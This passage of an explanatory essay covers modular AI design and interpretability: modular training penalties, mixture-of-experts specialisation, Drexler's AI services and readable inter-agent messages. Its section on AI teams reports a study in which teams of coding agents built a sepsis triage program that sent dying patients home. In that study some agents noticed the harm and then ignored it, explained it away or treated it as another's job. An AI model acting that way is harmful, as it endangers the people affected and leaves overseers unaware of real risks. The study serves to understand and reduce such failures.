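where *d* is the length of a connection, *w* is its weight and λ sets how much the penalty matters. (A similar penalty applies to the network's other adjustable numbers.) Every so often, the program also swaps the positions of two neurons if that shortens the connections.

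One network had to compute two formulas from four numbers, one using only the second and fourth numbers and the other only the first and third. The network split into two separate halves, which anyone can see in a drawing of it. The penalty did little harm to performance on easy tasks. Accuracy on handwritten digits fell from 98.5% to 98.0%. On three sets of formulas, the loss rose between 1.3-fold and 11-fold but stayed small.

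A visible module may still make little sense on its own. When Liu and colleagues trained a network to add on a 59-hour clock, it formed three parallel modules. Removing any one of them cut accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%, and the researchers think the modules vote on the answer. In *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, Rossigneux (2026) found that dense training also produced specialists that relied on one another, while sparse training produced modules that could work alone.

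*Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) extended the length penalty to networks that learn from rewards. Liu and colleagues tested it only on small problems and say it is unclear whether it would work on larger ones.

### What experts specialise in

Full-scale mixture-of-experts models are already divided into sub-networks called experts. A *router* in each layer chooses which experts handle each token. Researchers disagree about what experts do, so the name doesn't necessarily mean that one handles medicine and another law.

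The best evidence that experts have recognisable specialities comes from *SAE Interprets MoE* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers studied a Qwen model with 128 experts in each layer, eight of which handle any one token. They trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer's output and calculated how much each expert contributed to each of the autoencoder's features. In the layer they examined most closely, 62% of features had exactly one expert that typically supplied at least a fifth of the contributions.

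Expert 50 specialised in the programming language Java. An AI judge linked 87% of the features sampled from it to Java, compared with 2% of those sampled from the other experts. Other experts specialised in geometry or web pages. But 21 of the 128 experts mostly handled the form of text, such as punctuation, and expert 72 covered both algorithms and physical exercise.

Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) argue in *RouterInterp* that mixtures like expert 72 are typical. For each expert in a layer of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, they took the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose it and assigned each feature to one of about 50 topics. On average, an expert's features covered 11 topics. The features of an expert with a single speciality would all fall into one topic, while 20 random features would cover about 17.

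Lasy and colleagues suggest two reasons. Unrelated topics rarely occur together, so they interfere less when they share an expert. Training also pushes the router to use all experts about equally, which can make it spread a single document's tokens across many of them.

The two studies used different models. Lasy and colleagues measured when the router chooses an expert, while Zhuo and colleagues measured what the expert then contributes, which may be very little. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) instead describes experts as doing narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a system for typesetting mathematics. Most plausibly, many experts have recognisable jobs, some have several unrelated ones, and few cover a whole subject such as medicine. An investigator learns something useful from seeing that expert 50 contributed to an answer, but much less from seeing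 that expert 72 did.

Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, obtained more familiar divisions by adding a rule to training. All the tokens in a document have to choose their experts from one shared pool, while other documents can use other pools. When the researchers grouped tokens by the experts they used, the groups matched topics such as health or American politics. In an ordinary model trained on the same data, they matched categories such as prepositions. The rule cost little:

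| Test | Ordinary model | Modular model |
|---|---|---|
| Nine multiple-choice tests | 63.9 | 63.1 |
| Five tests with written answers | 59.7 | 57.9 |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 42.4 | 42.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version) | 19.3 | 18.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 13.9 | 12.0 |

Wang and colleagues say that the modular model matches the ordinary one, though it is slightly worse on four of the five rows of results. But its parts work much better without the rest of the model. When each model used only the quarter of its experts most relevant to each subject, the modular model's score fell by about 1 percentage point and the ordinary model's fell by about 10.

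This trade-off suits anyone who wants to run part of a model on a small computer, but it helps less with understanding the model. An investigator would know which experts to examine for a medical question, but a quarter of this 14-billion-parameter model still contains billions of parameters, and the training rule does nothing to make them easier to understand.

### Separate services with readable messages

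Engineers could also make each module a separate AI system. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that highly capable AI need not be a single agent with its own broad goals. People could instead combine many *AI services*, each built for a limited task, including some that develop and test other services. In his view, these services could together do whatever a single general system could.

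A lender might use one AI service to extract income and debts from bank statements, another to estimate the risk of default, a third to check the decision against the law and a fourth to write the letter. If the services exchange ordinary text and figures, a clerk can read every message. If the first service reports an income of £3,000 when the statements show £30,000, the clerk can find the fault without examining the inside of any neural network. The lender can also replace that service without retraining the others, or buy a second one from a different supplier and compare their answers. The inner workings of each service may still be incomprehensible, but the clerk has far less to explain.

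The main objection to modules is that a single model trained end to end tends to do better. OpenAI's voice assistant, for example, originally used three models: one turned speech into text, a second wrote a reply, and a third read the reply aloud. Anyone could read the messages between them. But when OpenAI introduced GPT-4o in May 2024, it explained that the second model received no information about the speaker's tone, background noise or whether several people were talking. GPT-4o replaced the three with a single model that takes in and produces sound. It also responded in about a third of a second, while the old system took several seconds.

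The text between the models was readable because it left so much out. A system trained end to end can pass along whatever helps the final result, including information no designer would have thought to include. Sutton describes the same pressure in *The Bitter Lesson*. Engineers could keep the separate services and train them together, but the messages might then take on meanings that human readers wouldn't recognize, because the training rewards results and not plain English.

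Drexler's picture has partly come true, in a different form. General-purpose models now do much of the work that specialised AI products did in 2019, but companies assemble copies of these models into teams, in which the copies have separate roles and communicate through written messages.

### What happened when AI agents divided the work

These teams can behave differently from their members. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that teams acted less ethically than single agents running the same model. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) investigated why.

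In the main experiment, AI agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and missing a case was fatal. The agents had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Meeting both goals was impossible because the test group had 28 sepsis cases among 100 patients, so catching 95% meant treating at least 27 people, at an average cost of at least $1,445 per patient. The researchers wanted to see which goal the agents would give up.

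Sometimes one agent did the whole job. In the basic team, a project manager divided the job into eight parts and gave each to a different coder. The coders could not message one another, but everyone could read the shared files. All the agents in a team used the same Claude model, and the researchers typically ran each arrangement about 30 times for each of five models.

Teams of Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, missed about 16 more of 28 sepsis patients than the same model working alone, a gap of 59 percentage points. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 points or less for two weaker models. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. Tests of a single agent, or of a team on one task, were therefore a poor guide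 to how a team would do on another task.

Srinivasan and colleagues suspected *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to somebody else. They had another AI model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the complete program on real data, noticed that it would harm patients and tried to fix it. Teams did these things less often. When agents did notice harm, some ignored it, explained it away or treated it as someone else's job. The table shows how many more percentage points of sepsis cases each arrangement caught than the basic team, averaged across models, and how much of that gain remained after a statistical adjustment for the three behaviours:

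| Arrangement | Gain over the basic team | Gain after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| One agent does everything | 24 | 4 |
| Team with a group chat | 13 | 3 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 | 6 |
| Team with a safety document | 15 | 14 |
| Team with both lead and document | 32 | 12 |

Adding a safety lead, a coder responsible for the safety of the whole program and allowed to change any part of it, restored most of the testing and fixing. The safety document, which the manager wrote before dividing the work, didn't increase testing but seems to have made the coders more cautious within their own parts. Combining the two was the most reliable remedy. The gain from the group chat could have been due to chance. Having agents review each part before accepting it did not reliably help either, even when the reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system.

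The explanation is less certain for the news task, where the three behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap in only one model. The evidence is also limited to Anthropic's models. A coder that stays within its assigned part isn't necessarily misbehaving, since an agent that rewrites others' work without permission can be dangerous too.

The experiment casts doubt on the idea that people can understand a system by understanding its modules. The parts were ordinary code and the instructions were in English, but a person could have read and approved all eight parts without learning that the finished program would send dying patients home. That behavior depended on how the parts worked together, so someone had to run the whole program to discover it.

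Yet readable messages made the failure much easier to investigate. The researchers could see in the transcripts whether any agent had tested the program and what the agents did when they found a problem. To answer the same questions about a single network, they would have had to interpret its activations.

### Where the boundaries have to fall

Modules help people understand a system when two conditions hold. The first is that the interfaces are narrow enough for someone studying one module to summarise the rest in a few facts. In the 67-million-parameter model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, a token of text can carry at most 15.6 bits, because the model chooses among 50,277 tokens. The running total between its layers has 768 numbers for each token, which at 16 bits per number can hold about 12,300 bits, nearly 800 times as much. The model may not use all of that capacity, but an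 investigator can't assume in advance which part is unused.

The task also has to divide where people would divide it. Reading a bank statement is a natural module, because the applicant's income is the same figure whoever uses it. Judging the risk may be harder to divide. A missed payment means something different if the applicant was in hospital than if they were gambling, and in either case it may matter less if a new job has since doubled their income. Engineers could give each of these facts to a separate service that returns a score, but the scores would leave out the connections between the facts. If the services exchange enough detail to preserve those connections, their interfaces are no longer narrow.

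Some questions can only be answered by looking at all the modules together, however well engineers choose the boundaries between them. Whether the lender treats people from one neighbourhood unfairly depends on which documents the first service misreads, how the second weighs the resulting figures and which errors the third lets through. Each service could pass its own tests while small biases add up across the three. As with the sepsis program, somebody has to be responsible for testing the whole system.
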